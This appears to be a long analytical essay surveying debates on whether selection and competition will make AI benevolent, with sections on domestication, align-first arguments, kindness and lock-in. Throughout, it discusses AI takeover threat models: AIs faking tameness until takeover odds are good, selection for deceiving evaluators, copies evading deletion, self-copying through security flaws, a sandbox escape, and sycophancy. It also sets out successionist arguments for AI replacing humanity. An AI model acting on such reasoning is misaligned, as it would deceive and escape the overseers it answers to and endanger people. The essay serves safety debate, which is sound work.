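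An AI doesn't need general intelligence to be dangerous in this way. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals although it has no mind. An AI doesn't need intent either. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts the paper's example of cyanobacteria, which changed the atmosphere through photosynthesis and made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms. An AI that copied itself efficiently could likewise take resources that people need to survive.

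Digital organisms have already evolved such behaviour on a small scale. More than thirty years ago, Tom Ray built Tierra, a virtual world in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Ray set no goal for the programs. Parasites evolved that saved effort by using their neighbours' copying code. Hosts then evolved resistance, and parasites of the parasites followed. Cooperative programs also appeared, but cheats invaded them. Tierra therefore supports Millidge's claim that cooperation can evolve without a designer, but not that it will last.

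AI could also evolve much faster than organisms, because its changes can be deliberate. Developers can merge two models, or add a small module that gives a model a new skill. An AI could work out which abilities it lacks and look for them in public code. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria picking up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria.

Resistance is also why the paper calls for complete control of replication. Suppose a million copies of an AI have escaped, and 100 of them can evade deletion half the time. A clean-up that removes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies would leave about 1,000 of them, along with 50 evasive ones. If the survivors multiplied back to a million in the same proportions, nearly 48,000 would be evasive. A second clean-up would leave about 950 ordinary copies and 24,000 evasive ones. If these also multiplied back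 to a million, almost half the population would survive a third clean-up.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the authors want humans to keep absolute, centralised control over AI reproduction. Their proposals include requiring human approval before an AI deploys itself, tracking modules and merged models as if they were genetic material, and testing routinely for deception. But absolute control is hard to maintain over models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer can't recall copies that are already on other people's computers.

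### What would count as a major transition

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be a major evolutionary transition, a concept that Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith made famous in a 1995 book. These transitions are rare events in which life changes how it stores information or what counts as an individual. Examples include the shift from RNA to DNA, which stores genetic information more stably, and the origin of multicellular organisms.

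*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) is about transitions that change the units of evolution themselves. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* similarly distinguishes changes in how information is stored from changes that also produce a new, higher-level unit of selection. When cells became parts of animals, for example, selection began to act on whole animals as well as on cells.

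AI shows some early signs of an evolutionary transition, such as teams of agents that work as a unit. However, according to The Brighter Side's account of the PNAS paper, two thresholds remain unmet because humans still maintain AI systems and deployment rules still limit their evolution. Open Forum adds that similar trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they don't yet show that AI counts as a transition.

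Open Forum also raises the possibility that humans and machines might evolve together into a new kind of individual. This is the version most favourable to humans, because an AI that couldn't spread without its human partners would have a stake in their survival. It wouldn't necessarily have a stake in their happiness or freedom, or in the survival of any particular person, just as an animal's body depends on its skin cells but constantly sheds them.

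### AI as a domesticated species

Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AIs undergo selection, but deny that we can infer much from this about whether they will be selfish. They compare evolving populations on dimensions taken from Godfrey-Smith, and on several of these AI development is far from the clearest biological cases of evolution.

| Feature | Clearest cases of Darwinian evolution | AI development |
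|---|---|---|
| New variants | Small, undirected changes | Often large, deliberate changes |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from competitors' ideas |
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Nearly perfect unless someone makes a change |
| Reasons for success | Mostly the individual's own features | Also its owner's market power |

Both sides use borrowed code as evidence. Müller and colleagues argue that it makes evolution faster and therefore more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich argue that when developers share improvements across lineages, the lineages mix and natural selection weakens. These claims are compatible, because borrowing speeds up change but also makes its direction depend more on whoever does the borrowing. That is reassuring while human engineers do the borrowing, but much less so if it is done by AIs looking for ways to spread.

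For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference from natural selection is that intelligent designers direct AI's evolution, as breeders do with animals. The usual test of domestication is who controls reproduction, which *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* traces back to the nineteenth century. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* applies this test to dogs and cats. Breeders put down dogs that attack people, or at least don't let them breed, so dogs have become friendly. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most roam and choose their own mates.

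On this view, competition need not make the competitors aggressive. Dogs at a breeder's compete to reproduce, but the breeder may choose the gentlest. Boudry thinks that AI companies, customers and regulators likewise favour obedient and helpful systems. An AI that insulted its customers would soon lose them, which supports this view. But the same customers might happily buy an AI that treats other people badly, such as one that overcharges a competitor's clients. Breeders also select for aggression in some guard dogs, and armed forces have obvious reasons to want it in AI.

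### The dispute over breeding

Boudry published a commentary, "Domesticated, not feral", in PNAS in 2026. In a longer version on his blog, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he addresses the objections that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had raised to the comparison with breeding.

Their main objection is that developers choose AIs for intelligence, which might help an AI escape, while farmers choose animals for traits like milk yield, which don't help a cow escape. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That is good evidence that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire for power, but it is weaker evidence about AIs that write software and deal with people, because a chess computer can't use its skill to deceive its owner or copy itself to another machine.

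The objection also leaves out that breeders selected for tameness as well as milk and meat. Tameness directly affects control, and selecting for it worked. But an intelligent AI might work out that it should act tame until it has been selected, which a bad-tempered dog can't do.

Another objection is that control isn't centralised. Anyone can modify an openly available model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops had thousands of breeders too, and that varied preferences make it less likely that all AIs will converge on selfishness. But varied preferences only help with traits on which breeders disagree, and Hendrycks's argument is about the selfishness that could accompany traits nearly all of them reward, such as the ability to make money.

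Müller and colleagues also expect some users to select for addictive, evasive or aggressive AIs. Boudry agrees, but blames the harm on human intentions, as when companies design cigarettes to be addictive. Victims are harmed either way, but the cause affects the choice of remedy, because laws can punish people who maliciously breed harmful AIs but can't punish a mutation.

They also disagree about how close AI is to evolving in the wild. The PNAS paper presents the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step in that direction. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry points out that humans chose the tests, and that an agent's success on them largely determines whether it has offspring. This makes the system an example of breeding, although humans now leave much of the work to the AI.

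In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability, but argue that the ability opens the way to uncontrolled evolution. Self-copying does remove one barrier, but a lasting population would also need to keep its machines running and pass useful changes on to new copies.

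The reply also uses the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that caution also causes harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that resulted from opposition to nuclear power. But he supports banning the release of self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides agree about the most dangerous case and differ mainly over how much else to restrict.

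A ban needs a way of telling which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose asking five things about an AI system:

- Can it create new instances of itself?
- Do changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code persist and pass to later versions?
- Can it produce variants, for instance by rewriting or retraining itself?
- Does anything, such as sales or success at evading detection, determine which variants spread?
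- Can it act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or rented servers?

An ordinary chatbot with no memory or tools meets few of these conditions. An agent that rented servers, improved its own tools and passed the improvements to its copies would meet them all. Rana and Singh mention an existing agent that refines its own instructions, skills and memory during a continuous run, so heritable change may come before free replication. They want developers to record each system's lineage and to forbid agents from acquiring cloud computers on their own.

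### Benevolence or the appearance of it

Even if humans stay in charge of AI reproduction, they can select only for what they can detect. Boudry cites evidence that newer models score better on alignment tests, and says that laboratories retrain models that behave deceptively. Successful domestication would produce these better scores, but so could selection for models that are merely good at passing the tests.

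Harris shows how this could happen in a model of AIs that design their own successors. If deceiving evaluators adds to the score an AI earns from its real ability, evolution selects for both ability and deception. Suppose one honest AI scores 6, a more capable honest one scores 9, and hiding mistakes adds 2 points. A deceptive version of the weaker AI scores 8, still below the capable honest one, while a deceptive version of the capable AI scores 11, the highest of the four.

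Boudry denies that present language models deceive in the biological sense, because a model's propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. That may be true of a single lie told to a user, but a model's general tendency to mislead does affect its propagation if evaluators' impressions influence which model a company releases and builds on. Harris's model requires only a link between fooling evaluators and getting computing power, not a wish to survive. Boudry himself describes today's AIs as "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic", and sycophancy is what breeders would get if they rewarded AIs for pleasing people rather than for helping them.

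Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. AIs would then gain nothing by charming the judges, but there would also be much less selection for kindness, because nobody has a well-defined task that measures it. Breeders who want benevolent AI therefore have to rely on judgement at some point.

Rare failures are another problem. Müller and colleagues argue that as AIs become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophes. If an AI passes 10,000 independent tests without a disaster, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95 per cent confidence level. In a million similar uses, that rate would mean about 300 disasters. The estimate also assumes that the AI behaves the same way in tests and in use.

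Boudry replies that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits, without knowing any genetics. But a breeder's mistake with one dog is usually a local problem, while a company's mistake with an AI may be repeated across millions of copies. In Harris's model, if there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be for humans, catastrophe remains possible even when evolution reaches the highest possible fitness.

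Humans in the model also have only partial control, because they decide which AIs' descendants get resources but the AIs design their own successors. An AI's long-run success depends less on its own score than on its descendants' average performance over many generations. A developer who tests only the present system may therefore approve a well-behaved AI whose successors behave badly.

### When humans stop choosing

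A domesticated population goes feral when it reproduces without human control. Boudry and Friederich have always said their reassurance holds only if this doesn't happen, and Boudry thinks it probably will at some point, through accident or malice. Commenters on *What Does AI Want?* point to a recent incident in which an agent system running OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows how containment could fail even if AI hasn't first evolved in the wild, though one escape doesn't create an evolving population.

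Feral animals give mixed evidence about whether friendliness would last. A commenter on Boudry's earlier essay notes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that humans shaped. But *What do we owe feral animals?* says that feral animals typically behave towards humans as wild animals do, and that separate feral populations can change genetically over time.

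How long friendliness lasts would depend on how much it slows reproduction. Suppose 99 per cent of feral AIs start out friendly to humans, and unfriendly ones reproduce 1 per cent faster. The friendly share falls to half after about 460 generations. If each generation takes three months, that is 115 years, which might be long enough to find a remedy. If each takes an hour, it is 19 days. With a 10 per cent advantage, the change takes only 48 generations, which is 12 years at three months per generation or two days at an hour per generation.

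AIs that design their successors could depart from these figures in either direction. An AI that cared about humans would have a reason to build the same concern into its successors, whereas a dog cannot choose the traits of its puppies. An AI that had only learned to please its evaluators would have no such reason once the evaluators were gone. Whether breeding had produced real or only apparent benevolence might therefore matter little while humans were choosing which AIs to keep, but a great deal once they stopped.

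Even so, Boudry doesn't expect feral AIs to end the world. He compares them to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a true catastrophe, and expects well-aligned AIs to hunt down the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, but an AI that can run its own power stations doesn't need humans the way a parasite needs its host. Boudry acknowledges the precedent that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but replies that those animals were no match for us, whereas feral AIs would face domesticated AIs. His reply relies heavily on the domesticated AIs, which would have to be at least as capable as the feral ones and still loyal to people.

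Avoiding extinction is also a very low standard. The Black Death left its human hosts far from extinct, but it killed at least a third of the people in Europe.

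## The case that alignment must be solved before takeoff

Boudry expects well-aligned AIs to hunt down the feral ones, but developers would first have to align those AIs. The align-first view holds that developers must do this before takeoff and may get only one attempt. Its best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, regardless of what selection might have done later.

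### Before and After

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods. In the first, called Before, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so people can test them, watch them fail and try again. In the second, called After, a superintelligence, or a group of them, could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers have to align AI during Before, and the alignment has to hold during After, in conditions nobody could safely test.

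They compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of your country. You could test Bob first by making him the mock dictator of a town and seeing whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the real job, so you learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army.

This could happen with an AI. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, not trying at 0, and a failed attempt at −10 because people would shut it down. It gains on average from trying only if its chance of success is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance, it would behave perfectly in every test, just like an AI with no interest in power. If its chances improved slowly, it might try when they were only slightly above 9 per cent and probably fail, which would at least warn people. But if it valued failure at −100, it would wait until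 its chance was above 50 per cent. Harsher penalties would therefore prevent weak attempts, but the first attempt would be more likely to succeed.

Developers could test a weak AI by tricking it into thinking it had a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for a fake weapon differs from one that can build a real weapon and understand it in detail. Researchers could also study an AI's internal states to predict what it would do with real power. But they would need a theory of how its mind changes as it becomes superintelligent, and they couldn't fully test that theory until lives depended on it.

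Even a theory with an excellent record can fail in new conditions. Newton's physics made accurate predictions for two centuries, with only a few hints that it was incomplete, such as a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. But anyone who used it to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would have missed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, but only when they understand what they are building much better than anyone understands AI.

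Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, predicts in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of present ones, so lessons from today's models will still be relevant. He also doesn't expect a single moment when AI becomes generally intelligent. Gradual progress helps because a method that worked on one model is more likely to work on a similar successor. But an AI's opportunities can change much faster than its abilities, for example if a company gives the same model control of its servers overnight.

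### Why selection gives no second try

Aviation became safe partly because engineers learned from accidents. Barak notes that it took 50 years for deaths per kilometre travelled to fall about a hundredfold. Engineers could keep learning because each crash killed only some people. A misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from the failure.

Suppose the first generation of AI beyond human control has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and selection halves the risk in each later generation.

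| Risk in the first generation | Risk in later generations | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Halves each time | 29% |
| 50% | None | 50% |
| 10% | Halves each time | 81% |

Suppose the first generation of superintelligent AI has a 50 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. Even if selection removed all the danger from later generations, humanity would still have only a 50 per cent chance of surviving. Reducing the initial risk to 10 per cent would help much more. This example assumes that a failure kills everyone. If some people lived, benevolence that spread among AIs later could still protect them, so the severity of the first failure matters a great deal.

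### Other ways to do the work of kindness

Optimists hope that training will make AIs kind, as evolution made humans kind. Soares summarises their case in *Niceness is unnatural*: psychopaths haven't replaced everyone else, which suggests that people do better if others can see that they really care. Soares agrees that kindness helped our ancestors leave more children, presumably by making alliances easier. But he argues that an AI could form alliances without kindness, for instance by building a record of honesty, letting others read its mind, or merging with its allies immediately.

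Millidge expects AIs to be capable of mind-reading and merging, and thinks both abilities would help cooperation. Soares's argument suggests that these abilities could also make kindness unnecessary. If an AI can prove that it will keep an agreement, its partner has less need of its affection. Affection would still be useful where an agreement can't cover every situation, because a friend will often help with a problem nobody foresaw.

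An AI that adopted some of its partners' aims would still need to settle many details, such as how much weight to give those aims, how long to stay patient and which kinds of cheating to punish. Humans settled these in ways that suited their ancestors' environment and their own brains. Power also corrupts people in ways we recognise, but Soares warns that a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI, and that nobody would know to guard against it.

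Empathy may depend on a similar accident. Soares thinks people probably use the same mental machinery to understand others as to understand themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI might represent humans and itself in completely different ways and never develop this response. He gives this as one example of how a different mind could learn different lessons from the same training.

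This is a good argument against assuming that kindness comes automatically with social life. It is weaker against the hope that developers can train AIs to be kind, because language models learn from human writing and developers deliberately reward considerate behaviour. Soares answers that the AI might discard what it learned once it began to reflect on itself.

### Becoming wiser without changing aims

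Hall expected AIs to become more moral as they got smarter. In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this happens to some people, but they attribute it to what those people already wanted to become. Like Fox and Shulman, they doubt that an AI would adopt kinder goals later. An AI that wanted only to make tiny titanium cubes would get better at making them as it got smarter, but if it came to value friendship or justice instead, it would make fewer cubes. Greater wisdom might only help it keep its factories running longer.

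An AI with many conflicting drives is more realistic, and it might well change its aims. Soares imagines an AI that is kind when a smiling human is in front of its camera but indifferent to people far away. When it notices the inconsistency, it could extend its kindness to everyone or drop it. Reflection can also change people for better or worse. A person who enjoys sneering at opponents might stop because of a slight doubt, while another might read some philosophy and become a nihilist.

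A commenter on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* argues that even a slightly kind AI would try to remain recognisably kind, because agents won't change themselves in ways they can see would horrify them. Oliver Habryka replies that the changes may not seem horrifying to the AI. He is horrified by the reasoning that leads some people to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, but those people endorse it. Either way, an AI's aims when it begins to modify itself matter a lot, and developers can influence them only before then.

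### Ruthlessness by default

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a different reason for pessimism in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to lie, cheat and steal whenever this benefits it, unless researchers invent new techniques to prevent this. He agrees that this would be strange to expect of a random mind. But an AI that can run companies for years or found new sciences isn't random, and something has to explain how it finds actions that work.

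Byrnes thinks that, in practice, an AI can become skilled in only two ways. It might imitate skilled humans, as he thinks language models mostly do, and pick up ordinary human decency along with the skills. Or it might be a consequentialist, meaning here that it searches for actions that achieve its goals. The search will consider any action that works, so if the goal is to make people happy, the AI may find that forcibly drugging them is the surest method. If its training penalises lying, it may learn to avoid getting caught. Hendrycks expected competition between companies to produce this behaviour, but Byrnes thinks the search algorithm would produce it even without competition.

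Byrnes also thinks imitation alone can't take AI far beyond human knowledge. He expects that either language models will fall short of superintelligence and a consequentialist design will reach it, or developers will turn language models into consequentialists. Discoveries by language models therefore wouldn't refute him, since he could credit them to training that rewards results. It would be better evidence against him if a superhuman AI pursued ambitious projects for years and stayed kind even when it could get away with cruelty.

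In reply to a commenter, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To match what humanity has invented, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that this selection would have to favour ideas that achieve goals, and that over the centuries it would dilute what the models had learned from humans.

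The commenter points out that humans pursue outcomes too, but their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. An AI that imitated humans well enough might copy both the pursuit of outcomes and the social instincts. Byrnes accepts that evolution gave humans these instincts and hopes programmers can do something similar for AI, but says nobody yet knows how. A good enough discovery could therefore overturn his prediction.

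We may also not need to solve the hardest version of the problem straight away. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that we don't need AIs whose long-term goals we'd be happy to see them pursue to extremes. This applies especially to AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research. Barak agrees that AI should help, but doubts it will have time to finish the work before it is widely used. He expects AI to be in use throughout society, including in dangerous applications, by the time it can do safety research at a superhuman level.

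### Could a little kindness be enough?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that people might survive an AI takeover because the AI might care about them slightly. He still thinks a takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, but he objects to claims that it would almost certainly kill everyone.

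Christiano defines kindness as a willingness to help weak agents get what they want when this takes very few resources. He thinks humans would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to it. An AI might need to devote only a trillionth. Anyone confident that an AI wouldn't do this must expect it to be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only example we have of a comparably intelligent mind.

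Whether a trillionth is enough depends on how much the AI controls. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, roughly twenty times humanity's present energy use, but Earth receives about 450 times as much sunlight as that. An AI that controlled only the Sun and spared us a trillionth of its output could power our cities while leaving our crops too little sunlight to grow. If it controlled 500 similar stars, it could leave Earth all its sunlight for less than a trillionth of the total. Sparing humans would therefore take a larger share of the AI's resources early on, before it had expanded.

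Christiano also answers Yudkowsky's argument that human kindness resulted from many accidents, about ten of which Yudkowsky lists, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand other people. Christiano replies that nobody has shown that humans were unusually lucky. Other minds will have their own routes to kindness, and AIs already have several, since developers train them to imitate people and reward them for being considerate. If there were ten independent routes, each with a one in five chance of working, at least one would work 89 per cent of the time. But the routes may not be independent, because a single feature of how companies train AI could block them all.

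The AI would also have to care in the right way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest it might grant every human wish, including a wish to destroy humanity. It might edit people to suit its tastes, much as we might edit painful parasites out of nature. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Christiano thinks most people who wanted to help another species would ask what it wanted and try something else if it objected. An AI could do the same, although people might still ask for things that would ruin their lives.

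Some commenters doubt that human kindness is a reassuring model for AI. One hates factory farming and wishes chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. Another points out that an AI with a trace of kindness could also have a trace of cruelty. Christiano agrees that an AI might want things that conflict with human survival, and says his argument is only about AIs that would otherwise be indifferent to us.

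He expects selection to have almost no effect on a trait that puts an AI at so little disadvantage, though others think competition would gradually eliminate it. He accepts that an AI would stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious disadvantage. His argument gives people some hope if alignment fails, but even by his estimate a takeover could easily kill billions.

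### Outnumbering an unaligned superintelligence

Barak argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence as long as the AI has strong enough opponents, because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. He compares such an AI to North Korea under Kim Jong Un, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. A country with those weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea today is a pariah state that ranks 178th in GDP per person.

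Barak treats intelligence, as a first approximation, as an amount of computing power that people can use for attack, defence or ordinary business. Societies spend far more on keeping the peace than criminals and rogue states spend on breaking it. Superintelligence would make both sides more effective, so defenders could keep control if they kept a large enough lead. Barak also thinks the resources needed for an attack rise faster than its size. It is harder to kill a thousand people in one attack than in many small ones, and extremely hard to kill everyone.

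One commenter replies that superintelligence could produce a century's worth of new technology in five years, and that defenders would have to stop every lethal invention in time. If ten such inventions appeared and defenders had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each, they would stop all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. A defence can also be possible in principle but come too late; nobody in 1825, for example, could have deflected an asteroid. Barak says he isn't promising safety, and that aligned AIs would need to dominate unaligned ones as thoroughly as the United States dominates North Korea.

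There might be no aligned majority. Another commenter notes that AIs can be much more alike than people, so one mistake in training could misalign most of them. Different companies may make different mistakes, which would reduce this risk. However, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any plan for superintelligences to police one another has the same problem as before, because people can test it only on weaker systems.

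If Barak is right, developers need to align only the AIs that control most of the computing power. He wants AIs to follow detailed specifications reliably, even when someone is trying to trick them, and acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how to do this.

### If AI successors were good

Others accept that AI may replace humanity but don't think this would necessarily be bad. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked people to imagine AIs taking over and killing everyone, and then to consider, "is it so bad?" Yudkowsky and Soares quote him in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a New York symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them.

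In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argues that AIs or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. He gives four reasons: nobody controls the world on humanity's behalf, researchers will eventually understand intelligence, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He considers this one of the universe's great transitions, comparable to the formation of stars, because life copies itself without understanding how it works, whereas AIs will be able to design other AIs. He says people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he says we should embrace this future with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

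Sutton's position is more moderate than this may sound. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and that change should be voluntary. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton wants some AIs, but not systems such as self-driving cars, to have something like the freedom of citizens. Still, even if power goes to the most intelligent, they may not use it well. Patel points out that thinking of AIs as our descendants isn't enough reason to hand them the future, because Nazis were human and we would not want to hand it to them.

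The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that we should engineer our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to artificial creatures with better lives. His premise is that we have a strong reason to make the world much better for future generations if we can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice to ourselves. But he assumes that we will be able to give these creatures whatever psychological traits we choose. That ability is very close to the one that proponents of the align-first view say nobody has yet, so Shiller's argument doesn't support letting an unaligned AI take over.

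The debate is clearer if we separate what happens to people alive today from how good the far future is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the disappearance of the human species from the loss of humanity's future potential, which successors might conceivably preserve.

| | Good far future | Bad far future |
|---|---|---|
| Living people survive | Humans flourish alongside new kinds of minds | An AI keeps some humans in a small habitat and wastes everything else |
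| AI kills living people | Happy successors inherit the world | Unconscious machines inherit it |

Happy successors would not compensate the people whom AI had killed. A utilitarian might reply that enough later happiness could outweigh those deaths, but *Eigenism* (2026) notes that this reasoning favours replacing fragile, expensive humans with larger numbers of contented digital minds. It proposes an ethics that gives weight to wellbeing connected to the existing community. Under this ethics, trillions of nearly identical AIs would share the weight given to what they have in common. This protects people alive now, but it could undervalue a happy AI because many others are like it.

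Yudkowsky and Soares care about the far future too. They want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, but fear that a superintelligence built in a hurry might not be conscious and probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with happy, conscious beings. In a parable by Soares, an AI kills everyone and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches. Christiano thinks this overlooks the more sympathetic version of the view held by Sutton and the economist Robin Hanson, in which AIs' values might be strange to us but produce a rich and interesting civilisation. After all, we have benefited from changes in values that our ancestors might have wanted to prevent.

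The late-selection view gives successionists another argument. If competition eventually made AIs benevolent towards one another, the far future could be good even after a takeover that killed everyone. Sutton's condition that change should be voluntary would protect people alive now only if AIs respected their refusal, and developers would have to build that respect into AIs before takeoff.

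## Whether selection goes on after takeoff

Competition can make AIs kinder after takeoff only if they still have rivals. An AI that controlled most of the world's computers, for example, could stop anyone from building a rival, and its aims would then last whether they were good or bad.

### Three ways takeoff could turn out

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the opposite worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), arguing that uncontrolled evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent life while gradually eliminating everything we care about. In one of his scenarios, digital minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs because this is efficient, until nobody conscious is left. In another, beings that spend time on hobbies and friendship lose out to beings that only work. Bostrom concluded that the only remedy might be a singleton that deliberately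 changes which traits bring success. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a machine or a dictator.

A singleton could thus protect existing benevolence, but it would also end the competition that optimists expect to produce benevolence.

An essay on LessWrong about whether competition will go on shaping values describes three scenarios. In the first, a single AI improves itself so quickly that it takes over with its aims fixed. In the second, an economy of AIs improves together, and each AI builds successors that share its values exactly. In the third, AIs can't copy their values reliably, so competition keeps changing those values. The essay gives the third scenario a probability of more than 30 per cent and argues that other writers on AI have neglected it.

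Exact copying alone wouldn't stop selection. Suppose AIs that want staples grow by 10 per cent a year and AIs that want paperclips grow by 5 per cent. The share that wants staples will keep rising even if no AI changes its values. The mix of values stays the same only if AIs with different values grow equally fast, or if they agree to stop competing and divide up the resources.

| Outcome | AIs' aims afterwards | Chance for benevolence to spread later |
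|---|---|---|
| Singleton with fixed aims | Stay as they were when it took control | Almost none |
| Many AIs agree to stop competing | Stay roughly in proportion to bargaining power | Little beyond what had spread by then |
| Lasting competition | Keep changing | Real, but selfishness could spread instead |

Writers often call the first two outcomes lock-in. One definition in *What is lock-in* requires that some property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel's narrower definition requires a singleton whose values don't change, and Riedel calls the lock-in global if it covers all life that originated on Earth.

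How long such a state could last is uncertain. The "most important century" series argues that this century may matter more than any other, partly because advanced AI could keep societies stable for billions of years. *Weak point in “most important century”*, by the same author, calls this claim, known as lock-in, one of the weakest parts of the argument and describes the series' treatment of it as hand-wavy. For people alive during takeoff, a much shorter period matters, because a singleton indifferent to them would need to last only a century to outlive them all.

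### Whether AIs can pass on their aims

The simplest reason to expect continued selection is that some aims help an agent compete. An agent that enjoys hard work will probably gain more resources than one that enjoys lying on a beach. But if the second agent is patient, it could work just as hard for a thousand years and then go to the beach. If every AI can postpone what it wants, they will all compete equally well and selection on aims will stop.

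The LessWrong essay replies that postponement works only if the AI keeps its aims during the wait. Over a thousand years the AI will replace itself many times, and it has to make sure that each successor still wants to go to the beach. An AI that is happy for any successor to hold power does not need these checks. Similarly, some human colonies broke away from their founding countries but became so influential that those countries still greatly influenced the world through them.

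For example, suppose two AIs could each double their numbers every generation. The careful one spends a tenth of its effort checking its successors, so it multiplies by 1.8, but all its successors share its aims. The reckless one doubles, but 5 per cent of its successors change their aims each generation, so the faithful ones, which keep its aims, multiply by 1.9. After 20 generations, the reckless AI has about three times as many faithful descendants as the careful one. It also has almost two unfaithful descendants for every faithful one, so selection has many new variants to act on. If 15 per cent changed their aims each generation, the careful AI would have more faithful descendants.

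Competition would therefore favour some care about successors' aims, but not the most possible. The essay speculates that the most competitive amount is lower where resources are unclaimed, such as an unsettled star system or an untried chip design, because speed matters more there and new designs are harder to check. If so, aims would be least stable during takeoff, when new designs appear fastest.

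A critic in the comments expects very little selection of this kind. An advanced civilisation that takes stars apart for energy could easily spare the resources to check a successor thoroughly, and a successor with hostile aims could be a disaster. An AI that wants paperclips would therefore spend ten times the resources to get a successor that also wants paperclips. It would probably build one improved successor at a time rather than several varied ones. The critic accepts that an early AI might find it hard to pass on its aims, but thinks it would have to solve the problem only once. After a few steps, AIs would reliably pass on their aims, leaving almost nothing for selection to act on.

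The author replies that the problem may get harder as minds get more powerful. A superintelligence could surely work out in five minutes how to align a human-level mind, but perhaps not how to align another superintelligence. Early AIs may also have little idea how their own aims work. Human values are spread across many habits and intuitions, and a neural network's values may be just as hard to read from the inside. Such an AI might lack the separate goal component that some writers imagine it could copy unchanged into any successor.

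The author has the stronger case about takeoff, and the critic about the distant future, when AIs will have had plenty of time to study one another. An AI that can't yet check its successors could refuse to build any, but only if it can safely fall behind less careful rivals. Together, these points weaken the late-selection view, because selection would act only for a short time, when recklessness has the greatest advantage, and then stop.

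A singleton might not end selection completely either. The essay suggests that parts of a singleton could still compete, and that a singleton that suppressed all internal competition might decay. If a singleton spread to other stars, its distant parts would also be hard to govern. But competition among the parts of a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily make any of them kinder to people.

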